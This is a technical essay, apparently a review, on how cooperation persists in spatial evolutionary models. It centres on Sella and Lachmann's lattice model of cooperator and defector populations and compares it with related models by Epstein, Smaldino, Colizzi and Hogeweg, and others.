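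For the maximum, Sella and Lachmann imagine an invasion without crowding that starts with one defector and n_max cooperators. Because crowding never raises fitness, the defectors in the real population cannot do better on average than those in the imagined one. Call their sum over the imagined invasion Z. R is then at least R* if

D + μ ≤ (a/d)/[(a/d)·n_max·t + Z·R*].

The right-hand side is always positive, so for any R* some pair of low rates satisfies the condition. The argument works for any crowding factor g(n) that never exceeds 1 and keeps the average population size below a maximum, as long as a lone cooperator's descendants eventually reach a fixed fraction of that maximum and stay there until defectors arrive.

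The guarantee is very conservative, however, because the proof assumes that all four neighbours are always full of defectors and ignores every cooperator that lives before the population reaches its ceiling. In the example with n_max = 1,200, Z is about 43,000, so D + μ must be below about 0.00000075 to guarantee R = 10. This limit is more than 500 times lower than in the simulation without crowding. At an isolated site with μ = 0.000002 (one of the rates that Sella and Lachmann use to illustrate the cycle), the first mutant appears after 500,000 cooperator-steps on average. Since S_d is at most about 43,000, R is above 11 even though μ exceeds the limit. Without crowding, the same payoffs give an R of 4.2 however rare mutation is.

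Few cooperators can leave a site even when R is high. Lowering D protects a site from its neighbours' defectors, but it also means that fewer of the site's own cooperators leave. On an isolated site, D/μ cooperators leave on average before the first mutant appears. If D is a tenth of μ, about one cooperator leaves for every ten such populations, even if both rates are low enough to make R very large.

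## When new cooperator populations replace those that die

If only one cooperator leaves every ten life cycles, cooperation disappears from the lattice no matter how high R is. Cooperation persists only if each cooperator population, on average, starts another before it dies. This depends on how many cooperators leave and where they land, because in Sella and Lachmann's model a cooperator can start a lasting population only on an empty site.

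### The replacement condition

Let ρ be the chance that a cooperator leaving a site lands on an empty one. A site sends out D·S_c cooperators per life cycle on average, so the number of cooperator populations stays constant when

D·S_c·ρ = 1.

In the cycle traced earlier, with a = 1.01, D·S_c was about 3.9, so the condition would hold if about 26% of the emigrating cooperators found an empty site. But that calculation left out defectors from neighbouring sites. Their arrival makes invasions start sooner, which reduces S_c, so a larger share of the emigrating cooperators must find empty sites.

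The condition can also be written with M and R. Cooperators make up R/(1 + R) of all migrants, so D·S_c equals M/(1 + 1/R), and replacement requires

M = (1/ρ)·(1 + 1/R).

For a given R, the smallest M that allows cooperation to last goes with the largest possible ρ. If that largest ρ is about the same for every R, the line between persistence and extinction has the form

M = C·(1 + 1/R),

where C is a constant. Sella and Lachmann use this formula as a rough guide to the shape of the line, which they call a phase boundary, a term from physics. With C = 1, a site must send out at least 1.25 migrants per cycle if R is 4, two if R is 1, and five if R is 1/4. In each case exactly one of them is a cooperator.

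The formula counts defectors only as migrants that establish no new populations. In the model, they also invade neighbouring cooperator populations and shorten their life cycles, so C is unlikely to be the same at low and high R. Finding the boundary more exactly requires calculating how the sites affect one another.

### A model with three states

In the full model, a site can contain any number of cooperators and defectors, and each mixture sends out different migrants. Sella and Lachmann therefore analyse a simpler version, based on the model with crowding, in which each site is empty, filled with n_c cooperators, or filled with n_d defectors. A cooperator that lands on an empty site fills it at once, and a defector that appears among cooperators takes over the site at once.

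| Change at a site | Cause | Probability per time step |
|---|---|---|
| Empty to cooperators | A cooperator arrives from a neighbouring site | (D/4)·n_c·I_c |
| Cooperators to defectors | A defector arrives, or a cooperator mutates | (D/4)·n_d·I_d + μ·n_c |
| Defectors to empty | The defector population dies out | P_d |

Here I_c and I_d are the numbers of neighbouring sites, out of four, that hold cooperators and defectors.

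These rules are nearly the same as those of Maynard Smith's patches of predators and prey, apart from the mutation term μ·n_c. The model leaves out growth, which took cooperators about 695 steps in the earlier example with crowding. This simplification is reasonable only if defectors usually take much longer than that to appear.

Only four quantities matter: D·n_c, D·n_d, μ·n_c and P_d. Doubling all four makes everything happen twice as fast and changes nothing else, so the outcome depends on three ratios between them.

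### The mean-field condition

Even this model is hard to solve exactly, because the fate of each site depends on its neighbours, whose fates depend on theirs. The mean-field approximation removes the difficulty by treating the state of each site as independent of the states around it. If p_e, p_c and p_d are the shares of sites that are empty, hold cooperators and hold defectors, every site then has 4·p_c neighbours with cooperators and 4·p_d with defectors on average. The shares change at the rates

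dp_c/dt = D·n_c·p_c·p_e − (D·n_d·p_d + μ·n_c)·p_c

dp_d/dt = (D·n_d·p_d + μ·n_c)·p_c − P_d·p_d,

and p_e is whatever remains. One steady state is the empty lattice. In any other, the first equation must be zero while p_c is not, which requires

D·n_c·p_e = D·n_d·p_d + μ·n_c.

This is the replacement condition again. The right-hand side is the rate at which defectors take over a cooperator population, so the population lasts for 1/(D·n_d·p_d + μ·n_c) on average. During that time, D·n_c cooperators leave it per unit of time, and a share p_e of them land on empty sites. Multiplying the average lifetime by D·n_c and p_e gives 1.

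Since p_e cannot exceed 1 and the right-hand side is never below μ·n_c, cooperation can last only if D·n_c is greater than μ·n_c, or

D/μ > 1.

The number of cooperators a site sends out before its first mutant appears doesn't depend on the size of its population, because a site with twice as many cooperators sends out twice as many per step but gets its first mutant in half the time. Sella and Lachmann found that whenever D/μ is above 1, the mean-field system has a steady state with cooperators. This is the only stable steady state, so the system reaches it from any start that includes some cooperators.

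As an example, measure time in average lifetimes of a defector population, so that P_d = 1, and let D·n_c = 2, μ·n_c = 1 and D·n_d = 1. Setting both equations to zero and eliminating p_c and p_d leaves

6·p_e² − 2·p_e − 1 = 0,

whose positive solution is p_e = 0.608. About 61% of sites are therefore empty, 18% hold cooperators and 22% hold defectors (the rounded figures add up to 101%). To check replacement, note that defectors take over a cooperator population at a rate of 1.215, of which 1 comes from mutation and 0.215 from migration. The population therefore lasts 0.823 units of time and sends out 1.65 cooperators. Multiplied by 0.608, this gives one new population per cycle.

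### Why neighbours make replacement harder

The condition D/μ > 1 does not depend on how many defectors are at a site or how long they survive, because in the mean-field calculation cooperator populations can always become so sparse that migrating defectors almost never reach them. Each cooperator population then needs to send out only one cooperator before its own mutants take over.

This cannot happen on a lattice, because every new population starts next to the one its founder came from. The parent population occupies one of the four sites to which the new population could send migrants. Later, defectors take over the parent population, and some of them migrate to the new one.

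With the rates in the example, a single cooperator population surrounded by empty sites sends out two cooperators on average before its first mutant appears, but some of them go to a site that an earlier migrant has already settled. Cooperators reach each neighbouring site at a rate of 0.5 and the first mutant appears at a rate of 1, so the chance that a given neighbour receives a founder before the first mutant appears is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. With four neighbours, this rough count gives an average of about 1.33 new populations instead of 2.

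Each daughter has only three empty neighbours, so it founds about one population even if the parent sends no defectors. Once the parent's site holds defectors, they reach the daughter's site at a rate of 0.25 and die out at a rate of 1, so there is a 20% chance that at least one arrives before they die out. The estimate of one new population per daughter ignores sites that empty again in the meantime, so it is not an exact threshold. Still, rates that keep 39% of sites occupied in the mean-field calculation seem to leave little or no margin on a lattice.

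Sella and Lachmann's simulations of the full model show the same weakness in the approximation. They set D/μ to 3 in two runs. Cooperation persisted with a = 1.01. With a = 1.06, an early population surrounded by empty sites sent out more than one cooperator, but defectors migrating between sites eventually destroyed every population on the lattice.

To include some of this, Sella and Lachmann also used a second-order approximation, known in physics as the Bethe–Peierls approximation. It follows a site and its four neighbours. The site can be in three states and its neighbours in 15 combinations, which makes 45 cases. The approximation can reflect that defectors are more common next to cooperators than elsewhere, but it ignores longer-range patterns.

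They then compared both approximations with simulations on lattices of 32 × 32 sites:

| | Three-state model | Full model without crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | n_c/n_d = 2, P_d = 0.01 | b = 0.9, c = 0, d = 1.6, D = 0.01 |
| First quantity varied (50 values) | D/μ from 1.1 to 5.0 | R from 0.4 to 10, by changing a |
| Second quantity varied (50 values) | D·n_d/P_d from 0.1 to 6.8 | (D/μ)·(1 + 1/R) from 2 to 10, by changing μ |

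Each grid contains 2,500 combinations. Every run in which cooperation lasted is plotted as a point, with R and M measured over a period much longer than a life cycle. The phase boundary is the line below which no points appear.

The boundaries had roughly the predicted shape, with more migrants needed where R was low. The first-order boundary was the lowest, followed by the second-order boundary and then the simulated ones, so cooperation on a lattice needs more migrants than either approximation predicts. This comparison is a direct test for the three-state model but less direct for the full model, because neither approximation includes the full model's gradual growth and decline.

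At high R, the full model's boundary also depends on very small populations. At R = 10, a is about 1.014 and μ is between about 0.001 and 0.0055, so an isolated site has about four to fourteen cooperators when its first mutant appears. Chance strongly affects groups this small, and the boundary might lie elsewhere for larger populations.

Both methods are weakest near the boundary. As the rates approach it, occupied sites become rare, and Sella and Lachmann suspect that the states of distant sites become correlated, which neither approximation allows for. The time a simulation needs for an accurate measurement also grows without limit there.

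Cooperation can persist in Sella and Lachmann's model because individuals are divided among separate sites, but closeness between the sites makes persistence harder. In Nowak and May's model, closeness helps cooperators because neighbours raise each other's payoffs. But neighbouring populations in Sella and Lachmann's model exchange only migrants, and a cooperator that joins other cooperators makes almost no difference.

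Closeness between groups can help cooperation when the groups interact in ways other than migration. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, placed groups of about 100 individuals on a ring, where each group played a prisoner's dilemma with its two neighbours in addition to the games among its own members. When a group died out, half of a dividing neighbour immediately took its place. Cooperation reached higher levels when groups competed mainly with their neighbours than when the best group on the whole ring divided or the worst died. Individuals in this model do not migrate on their own, so defectors from a failing group cannot move into neighbouring groups.

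### Why a replacement of exactly one is not a coincidence

In a 1976 review of group selection, Maynard Smith proposed a criterion under which a steady state with both cooperators and defectors looks fragile. As Sella and Lachmann summarise it, he counted the new defector populations that migrants from a patch with defectors start before the patch dies out. If the average is above 1, defectors take over everywhere, and if it is below 1, they disappear and cooperators prevail. Lasting coexistence would then require an average of exactly 1, and so a precise and unlikely combination of rates.

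In Sella and Lachmann's model the relevant count is of cooperator populations, because cooperators might fail to replace themselves, while mutation keeps producing defectors. Otherwise the objection applies unchanged. They reply that the count results from the dynamics and is not a fixed property of the organisms. If each population begins to send out fewer cooperators, fewer sites fill up, and each emigrating cooperator has a better chance of finding an empty one.

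The mean-field example makes this easy to see. The table keeps D·n_c = 2, D·n_d = 1 and P_d = 1, and changes only the mutation rate:

| μ·n_c | Cooperators sent out per cycle | Empty sites | Sites with cooperators | New populations per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.61 | 38% | 35% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 61% | 18% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.24 | 81% | 7% | 1 |
| 2 or more | 1 or fewer | 100% | none | n/a |

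When the mutation rate triples from 0.5 to 1.5, the number of emigrating cooperators falls by more than half, but the share of empty sites more than doubles and replacement stays at 1. This is expected, because the members of any population of constant size leave one descendant each on average, and the same applies to cooperator populations when their number is steady.

The same adjustment corrects accidental losses. Suppose an accident empties half of the occupied sites in the case with μ·n_c = 1. About 80% of sites are then empty and only 11% hold defectors. Each cooperator population then founds about 1.45 others, so the number of populations rises again until empty sites become scarcer.

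I take this to be a good answer to the objection, although it has a limit.

The share of empty sites cannot exceed 100%, so the adjustment fails once a population surrounded by empty sites founds fewer than one new population on average. On a lattice it fails sooner, because the parent population always occupies some of the space. Sella and Lachmann base their argument for this stability on the mean-field analysis and the simulations, and they note that a more precise treatment would have to consider how often new populations arise next to defectors.

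### How migration helps and harms

When local populations die out for reasons unrelated to their neighbours, migration only helps. *Fixation and extinction in time-fluctuating spatially structured metapopulations* (Asker, Swailem and colleagues, 2025) models two competing strains of bacteria, neither a cooperator nor a defector, in small local populations that die out by chance. Let ψ be the average number of migrants a population sends out in its lifetime. If ψ is below 1, all the populations soon die out. If ψ is above 1, the share of occupied sites settles near (ψ − 1)/ψ, where ψ times the share of empty sites equals 1.

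The threshold can be very sharp. In Asker and colleagues' model, ψ is approximately m·e^K, where m is the migration rate per cell and K is the number of cells that a site supports. With m = 0.0001, ψ is 0.3 when each site supports 8 cells, which leads to extinction. With 10 cells per site, ψ is 2.2 and 55% of sites are occupied. With 12, ψ is 16 and 94% are occupied. Like Sella and Lachmann's first approximation, the formula ignores correlations between neighbours, and Asker and colleagues caution that it is inaccurate on grids unless ψ is well above 1.

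A higher m always raises ψ in that model, whereas a higher D in Sella and Lachmann's model also brings more defectors to healthy populations. They looked for an upper limit on M by extending their second grid until (D/μ)·(1 + 1/R) reached 26, and cooperation persisted in every additional run. But they kept D at 0.01 and lowered μ, so these runs show that cooperation survives rarer mutation, but not that it survives more frequent migration. At a high enough D, the sites would mix so thoroughly that they behaved like one population, in which cooperators lose.

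Too little migration can also eliminate cooperation. Hernández-Navarro, Distefano and colleagues (2025), in *Slow spatial migration can help eradicate cooperative antimicrobial resistance in time-varying environments*, simulated drug-resistant bacteria that protect others by breaking down the drug. Repeated shortages wipe out the resistant cells at some sites, and migrants bring them back. Below a critical migration rate, migrants return too slowly to offset the losses, and resistance tended to vanish from the whole 20 × 20 grid. This critical rate ranged from about 0.00003 to 0.01 per generation in the conditions they examined. However, the sites never empty, and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma because resistant cells have an advantage when they are rare.

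A model without chance shows why it matters that migrants arrive one at a time. *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration* (Das Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2026) models two colonies based on a queenless ant, *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, whose small workers cooperate while larger ants only reproduce. As in Sella and Lachmann's model, a colony of defectors cannot sustain itself. The equations treat the numbers of ants as continuous quantities, and if cooperators and defectors migrate at the same rate, both colonies always die out.

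With two colonies, the share of cooperators can only fall in the colony where it is larger, because defectors gain on cooperators there and immigrants from the other colony include a larger share of defectors. The same argument holds for any number of colonies, because no colony's share of cooperators can rise above the current highest share.

In Sella and Lachmann's model, cooperators and defectors also migrate at equal rates, yet cooperation can last because a single cooperator landing on an empty site starts a population with no defectors, even if it came from a site that defectors were about to take over. This never happens in a continuous model, because a small fraction of a defector arrives with every cooperator. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty found that their colonies could survive if defectors migrated more often than cooperators, and especially if residents killed some of the immigrants.

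### What persistence means on a finite lattice

Cooperation eventually ends on any finite lattice, because there is always some chance, however small, that mutations and invasions destroy every population before a cooperator reaches an empty site. Once all the sites are empty, nothing can refill them. Strictly speaking, a steady state with cooperators exists only on an infinite lattice.

In practice, a lattice can take an extremely long time to empty. If one lattice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of emptying within a certain period, two such lattices with no contact have a 1 in a million chance of both emptying in that period, and four have a 1 in a trillion chance of all emptying. Joining them lets defectors cross, but it also lets cooperators from one part resettle another. Sella and Lachmann report that the time to extinction grows very fast with lattice size. In the range where they judged cooperation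 to persist, no lattice emptied in thousands of simulations, each lasting hundreds of thousands of generations.

Persistence in the simulations therefore means that cooperation lasts far longer than a life cycle and that the expected time until it dies out rises steeply with the number of sites. Sella and Lachmann also argue that large lattices reach the same steady state from any reasonable starting state, but they show this only for the mean-field version of the model.

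The difference between an infinite and a finite lattice can matter for a small habitat. Close to the phase boundary, few sites are occupied at any time, so a run of early invasions could empty a habitat of a few dozen patches even at rates that would sustain cooperation on a much larger lattice.

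## Why smaller gains or higher costs can help cooperation last

Changing the payoffs can also determine whether cooperation persists or dies out on a lattice. Surprisingly, cooperation can die out when a, the payoff cooperators earn from one another, is higher. In the two lattice runs compared earlier, cooperation lasted when a was 1.01 and died out when a was 1.06. Sella and Lachmann also varied a between 1.001 and 1.035 with everything else unchanged, and cooperation no longer lasted once a rose above about 1.0175.

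Well before that point, raising *a* towards 1.0175 reduced the share of occupied sites, the total number of cooperators and the ratio of cooperators to defectors.

### Larger populations feed more defectors

The reason lies in how many cooperators a site holds when the first defector appears. As in the earlier example, the first mutant appears after 10,000 cooperator-steps on average, whatever the value of a. A fast-growing population gets through those cooperator-steps in less time and with more members:

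| a | Cooperators when the first mutant appears | R | Result on the lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | about 50 | 8.2 | Cooperation lasts |
| 1.01 | about 100 | 4.2 | Cooperation lasts |
| 1.0175 | about 175 | 2.5 | Close to the boundary |
| 1.06 | about 600 | 0.87 | Cooperation dies out |

The second column assumes that no defectors arrive from outside, and the third comes from the formula for R.

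At an isolated site with a = 1.06, the first mutant appears after about 110 steps. One defector among 600 cooperators hardly slows their growth, so the cooperators multiply for about 40 more steps and peak at around 4,100. The defectors then reach about 4,500. Over the whole cycle, about 47 cooperators and 55 defectors leave the site, compared with 3.9 and 0.9 when a = 1.01.

The 47 emigrating cooperators are less of an advantage than they might seem, because they have only four neighbouring sites to settle. Each of those sites also receives about 14 defectors on average, and a single defector can start an invasion. Only three of the 47 cooperators leave before the first mutant appears, the same number as with a = 1.01, because D/μ is the same. But defectors are now present for about two thirds of the cycle, instead of less than a quarter.

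When many sites on the lattice are occupied, defectors from neighbouring populations usually invade a population before it grows this large. In Sella and Lachmann's simulations, as the parameter *a* rose towards the boundary, the number of cooperators leaving a site stayed roughly constant while the number of defectors leaving increased. They conclude that for cooperators surrounded by defectors, "keeping a low profile might be a good idea".

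### Why crowding matters

The argument assumes that populations are still growing freely when defectors invade. In the earlier example with crowding, raising a from 1.01 to 1.06 increases the maximum population only from about 1,010 cooperators to about 1,060, so a defector that arrives after growth has levelled off finds just 5% more cooperators to exploit. The population also reaches full size in about 120 steps instead of 695, which leaves more time to send out cooperators before an invasion. A higher a should therefore help cooperation last under these conditions. Sella and Lachmann demonstrate the harmful effect only for growth without crowding.

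Between these two cases, crowding can limit the harm without removing it. With μ = 0.0001, the first mutant would still appear among about 100 cooperators when a = 1.01 and about 600 when a = 1.06, both well below the ceiling. But the ceiling would prevent the later rise from 600 to 4,100. In a real habitat, the harm from a high value of a would depend on how full a patch usually is when defectors reach it.

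### Could this slow the evolution of better cooperators?

Sella and Lachmann conjecture that this effect may prevent cooperation from improving by a large amount in a single step. Suppose a new type of cooperator appears with a much higher a than the existing one. Its populations produce so many defectors that they destroy neighboring populations, including those founded by their own migrants. The new type then dies out, and the older, less productive cooperators survive.

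Sella and Lachmann also describe a way around the obstacle. Competition for common resources, which might explain why defectors cannot live alone, could also leave the old cooperators unable to sustain themselves. The old cooperators would then act as defectors, and the system could settle into a new steady state with larger populations. The outcome depends on how the two types of cooperator interact, but they did not simulate a lattice containing both. The conjecture is plausible for a large improvement at a site without crowding, but little can be inferred from it about small improvements, which would only slightly change the number of emigrating defectors.

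### Epstein's mobile individuals

Sella and Lachmann point to a similar effect in an earlier model with no separate local populations. In Epstein's *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998), each site on a 30 × 30 lattice holds at most one individual. At each step, an individual moves to a random site within reach, plays against one random neighbour and adds the payoff to its wealth. It dies if its wealth falls below zero. If its wealth exceeds 10 and an adjacent site is free, it produces an offspring of the same type there and gives the offspring 6 units of wealth.

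The standard payoffs are d = 6, a = 5, b = −5 and c = −6. These are amounts of wealth, so the line between gain and loss is 0 instead of 1. Cooperators gain wealth when they meet each other. A newborn defector that meets only other defectors falls from 6 units to 1 at the first meeting and dies at the second.

In a simulation that started with 100 randomly placed individuals, cooperators formed groups within about 15 steps and soon outnumbered defectors. Across 30 runs, Epstein counted an average of 779 cooperators and 121 defectors at step 500, which together filled the lattice. Individuals in those runs could live forever, so a cooperator deep inside a group could become too rich for defectors to ruin. Limiting lifespans to 100 steps removed this protection and made the numbers fluctuate more, but the average number of cooperators hardly changed (784).

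Epstein then lowered a and kept the other payoffs the same. At a = 2, cooperators did worse than at a = 5, defectors did better, and the fluctuations grew. At a = 1, the fluctuations became large, irregular cycles. In one run, cooperators dominated the lattice by step 60, but defectors appeared around the edges of the cooperators' territory and had nearly eliminated them by step 160. With few cooperators left, the defectors mostly met each other and died. By step 240, the cooperators had spread again.

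This is close to the life cycle in Sella and Lachmann's model, with a stretch of territory in place of a site. In some runs at a = 1, both types survived. In others, the cooperators died out, followed by the defectors. In still others, the cooperators became so sparse that the defectors destroyed one another first, and the remaining cooperators took over the lattice. This last outcome could not happen at a = 5, because there were always enough cooperators to keep some defectors alive.

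The lowest payoff therefore sometimes gave cooperators the best possible result, but Epstein warns that this advantage "is not robust" and does not report how often it occurred. Cooperators did worse at a = 2 than at a = 5, and a = 1 also led to total extinction in some runs, so the model only weakly supports the idea that smaller gains help cooperators. It more strongly supports the turnover that Sella and Lachmann describe.

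Epstein also made half of all offspring mutate to the type opposite their parent's, and both types were still present after 10,000 steps. This test is weaker than it appears, because at that mutation rate an offspring is equally likely to be either type regardless of its parent, so cooperators keep appearing as long as anyone reproduces.

### When every individual pays more

Another experiment in Epstein's model added 6 to all four payoffs, giving d = 12, a = 11, b = 1 and c = 0. Defectors could then survive by playing one another, and they took over the whole lattice. Subtracting 6 units from every individual at each step restored the original payoffs and brought back the cooperators. Epstein concluded that harsh conditions may favour cooperation, just as people with plenty of food have no need to farm together.

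The comparison involves only two levels of harshness, which differ in whether defectors can survive alone. Even this difference may not be essential. In another run, Epstein added 10 to a set of payoffs with a = 1, so that every meeting was profitable, but cut the maximum lifespan to ten steps, and cooperators still took over. Old age, unlike starvation, empties sites whatever their occupants do, so a steady supply of free sites may have been enough for cooperators to spread.

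Space was still necessary. When Epstein paired individuals at random from the whole population, only defectors remained, even with the original negative payoffs.

Smaldino, Schank and McElreath (2013), in *Increased Costs of Cooperation Help Cooperators in the Long Run*, studied the effect of costs more systematically. Their model resembles Epstein's, with individuals that move about a lattice, store energy and die when it runs out. They varied the cost of living, which is the amount every individual loses at each step, and the cost of unreciprocated cooperation, which is the amount a cooperator loses when it meets a defector.

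Two later projects at Delft University of Technology describe the rules in detail. According to Gevers's *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, the payoffs are d = 5, a = 3 and b = 0, while c is zero or negative. Individuals start with between 1 and 50 units of energy and can store up to 150. An individual with at least 100 units and an empty site nearby can use 50 to produce an offspring that starts with 50.

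The cost of living affects how long individuals survive. Suppose c = −1 and individuals start with 25 units and play at every step. With no cost of living, a cooperator that meets only defectors lasts 25 steps, while a defector that meets only defectors lasts forever because it neither gains nor loses. With a cost of living of 1.5, the cooperator lasts only 10 steps and the defector about 17. Cooperators that meet each other still gain 1.5 units per step.

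Raising the cost of living hurts exploited cooperators first. Smaldino and colleagues found that harsh conditions increase the defectors' advantage in the short run, because exploited cooperators die when they run out of energy. In the long run, however, groups with too few cooperators cannot survive, and cooperators spread. Gevers describes the same pattern, in which a harsher environment makes the number of cooperators fall further at first and then recover more strongly.

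Recovery is not guaranteed. Van Gelderen and Yorke-Smith, in *Variability of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran the model 480 times on a 50 × 50 lattice, starting with 250 individuals of each type. They tried four costs of living and four values of c between −0.25 and −2.5. Half of the runs capped the population at 50% of the sites. Each run ended when one type died out, or after 100,000 steps:

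| Cost of living | Cooperators died out and defectors thrived | One type died out with fewer than 250 individuals left | Both types still present at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 of 120 runs | 0 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7 | 113 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

A moderate cost of living kept a thriving population of defectors from replacing the cooperators. A high cost of 2.25 units ended in a crash every time, even though cooperators earn 3 units from each other. An individual incurs the cost at every step but earns nothing when it finds no partner. Almost all the losses came within the first 5,000 steps, during the initial fall that Gevers describes. The middle column may overstate the danger, because the runs stopped as soon as one type was gone. If a few cooperators outlived the defectors, they might have recovered.

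The first row also depends heavily on the cap. In 45 of the 50 runs where defectors took over, the cap limited the population to half of the lattice. When there is no cost of living, defectors who meet only each other lose nothing, so they can keep the population at the cap indefinitely and leave cooperators no room to reproduce.

The other cost, the victim's loss from being exploited, did not have the same benefit in these runs. Increasing it made the early loss of one type more likely. Excluding runs with the highest cost of living, which was always fatal, one type died out in 3 of 90 runs with c = −0.25 and in 32 of 90 with c = −2.5. These figures count extinctions and do not measure how common cooperators were in the surviving runs, so they do not directly contradict Smaldino and colleagues. They suggest that the two kinds of cost should be considered separately.

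Whether cooperation in this model lasts through turnover or through stable clusters seems to depend on how harsh conditions are. Smaldino (2013), in *Cooperation in harsh environments and the emergence of spatial patterns*, found a critical cost of living for each set of payoffs. Below it, clusters of cooperators slowly expand into dense, branching patterns despite the defectors around them. Above it, cooperators spread quickly, but defectors then invade their territory and leave a web-like pattern. The second case is closer to dynamic persistence, although the invasion leaves a connected web of cooperators instead of destroying a whole local population.

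### Waves of cooperators

All the models so far fix how much a cooperator gives. *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation* (Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2016) lets the amount evolve. Individuals live on a lattice, at most one per site, and each produces between 0 and 10 units of a public good. The producer's site and the eight neighbouring sites receive equal shares. Each unit yields a total benefit of 10, and only the producer bears the cost.

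Individuals next to an empty site compete to fill it, and those with a greater surplus of benefits over costs are more likely to succeed. An individual without a surplus cannot reproduce. Everyone has the same 20% chance of dying at each step, so defectors do not kill anyone directly. A population disappears when its members can no longer replace those that die. Offspring usually produce the same amount as their parent, but in 5% of births the amount changes slightly at random.

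Colizzi and Hogeweg kept the benefit at 10 and varied the cost per unit:

| Cost per unit | Production in the long run |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | Rises to the maximum |
| 2 to 3 | Falls to about the minimum needed for survival |
| Above 3 | High in most individuals, almost zero in a minority |

In the first two rows, cooperation declines as its cost rises, as is usually expected. A ninth of the benefit returns to the producer, so a producer gains from making a unit that costs less than about 1.11. At a slightly higher cost, relatives who live close together still benefit enough from each other's production for it to persist. At costs between 2 and 3, that benefit is too small, and individuals who produce less leave more offspring until production falls to the lowest level at which the population can survive.

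The third row, where the cost is 4.5, is the surprising one. At that cost, an individual surrounded by empty sites loses about 3.4 units for every unit it produces, and it has a surplus only if at least four of its neighbours produce as much as it does. Colizzi and Hogeweg started a population at this cost with high producers, and production fell quickly. In large areas it dropped below the level needed for survival, and all the individuals there died out. As the survivors spread into the empty space, they split into two lines of descent, one that produced a great deal and one that evolved to produce nothing.

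Cooperators and defectors form travelling waves. Cooperators at the front reproduce into the empty space ahead. Defectors follow, invade the cooperators and die out when they have none left to exploit, which leaves empty space for another wave. The wave moves through births at the front and deaths at the back, so no individual needs to travel far. New waves arise when old ones collide.

To find out why production rises, Colizzi and Hogeweg turned off mutation and measured how fast each type spread along a narrow strip. Cooperators advanced into empty space faster when they produced more, and slower when the cost was higher. Defectors invaded cooperators faster when the cost was higher, but how much the cooperators produced did not affect the speed of the invasion. When two types of cooperator competed at the front, the one producing 6 units displaced the one producing 5. Behind the front,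 individuals producing 0.2 units displaced those producing 1.

Selection therefore favours generosity at the front, where cooperators expand into empty space, and selfishness at the back, where defectors invade. A higher cost helps defectors invade and clear space faster, so cooperators spend more of their time expanding. The process is self-limiting because generous cooperators fill empty space quickly, leaving less for later expansion.

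This result contrasts with Sella and Lachmann's conjecture that improved cooperators may destroy themselves, since better cooperators win on Colizzi and Hogeweg's lattice. One likely reason is that each site can hold only one individual, so a more productive group expands faster but cannot become denser and give defectors more cooperators to exploit. The changes are also small, at most 0.05 units per mutation. Neither condition holds in Sella and Lachmann's scenario, which involves a large improvement at an uncrowded site.

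Mixing the population destroys the waves. Production then falls and everyone dies out, as in a well-mixed population with b below 1. The lattice must also be much larger than the patterns on it, because defectors could clear all the territory at once on a small lattice. Colizzi and Hogeweg used up to 2048 × 2048 sites. The results held for other death rates, movement rates and benefits, as long as the ratio of benefit to cost stayed the same. They also held when producers received nothing from their own production.

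### The dispute over whether clusters can be invaded

Colizzi and Hogeweg contrast their result with two earlier studies, one by Smaldino and colleagues, in which a lack of cooperation leads to death. They argue that cooperation in those studies survives in almost static clusters that defectors cannot invade. In their own model, defectors can always invade, and do so faster as costs rise. They also object that the earlier studies fixed the two strategies in advance, so nobody could tell whether a slightly more or less generous type would have displaced those strategies.

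The second objection is sound, and it also applies to Sella and Lachmann and to Epstein. The first is too strong for the 2013 model. Smaldino's follow-up describes defectors breaking into cooperators' territory in very harsh environments. Van Gelderen and Yorke-Smith quote Smaldino and colleagues as reporting occasional bursts of cooperators, followed by rapid exploitation and then the death of the defectors. In their own capped runs, they also saw large, irregular swings of this kind. The models therefore differ only in degree, since the 2013 model has occasional invasions rather than continuous ones.

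### Different costs, different causes

Smaller gains and higher costs help cooperation for different reasons in these models, so it would be a mistake to combine the results into a general rule that hardship promotes cooperation. In Sella and Lachmann's model, a smaller gain helps because it keeps populations small until defectors arrive. In the models of Epstein and of Smaldino and colleagues, a cost of living helps mainly because defectors cannot live without cooperators to exploit. In Colizzi and Hogeweg's model, a high cost of contributing helps because it clears space faster, and expansion into that space selects for larger contributions.

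The formula for R makes it possible to compare several kinds of cost within one model. Take the payoffs with which cooperation died out (a = 1.06, b = 0.95, c = 0.8 and d = 1.2) and subtract 0.05 in different places:

| Who loses 0.05 | Payoffs that change | R |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | 0.87 |
| Cooperators who meet defectors | c | 1.03 |
| Cooperators who meet cooperators | a | 4.2 |
| All cooperators | a and c | 5.2 |
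| Everyone | all four | 10.4 |

These costs all improve the ratio of cooperators to defectors among the migrants, but by very different amounts. Charging only exploited cooperators ends an invasion sooner, but cooperators are still numerous when it begins. Charging everyone has the largest effect because cooperators grow more slowly before the invasion and defectors die twice as fast afterward. A charge above 0.06 would reduce a below 1 and eliminate cooperators even without defectors, much as the highest cost of living did in the Delft runs.

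Sella and Lachmann simulated only the first and third of these cases. The other rows give only the formula's predictions about the migrants and do not show whether cooperation would last. The payoffs in this model do not evolve, so the rows also leave out the mechanism most important to Colizzi and Hogeweg's account.

### A survival cost that works without space

High costs can favour cooperators even without a lattice. In *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, Smirnov (2025) considers pairs of individuals who play the prisoner's dilemma for several rounds. Each individual either always cooperates or always defects. After each round both players incur a survival cost, and a player who cannot meet it dies. The survivor has no partner for the remaining rounds.

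If an exploited cooperator dies after the first round, the defector earns d once. Two cooperators who keep each other alive earn a in every round. Cooperation is then stable against rare defectors if the number of rounds is greater than d/a. When survival is a matter of probability, the condition becomes

x/z > d/a,

where x is the expected duration of a partnership between two cooperators and z is that of a partnership between a cooperator and a defector.

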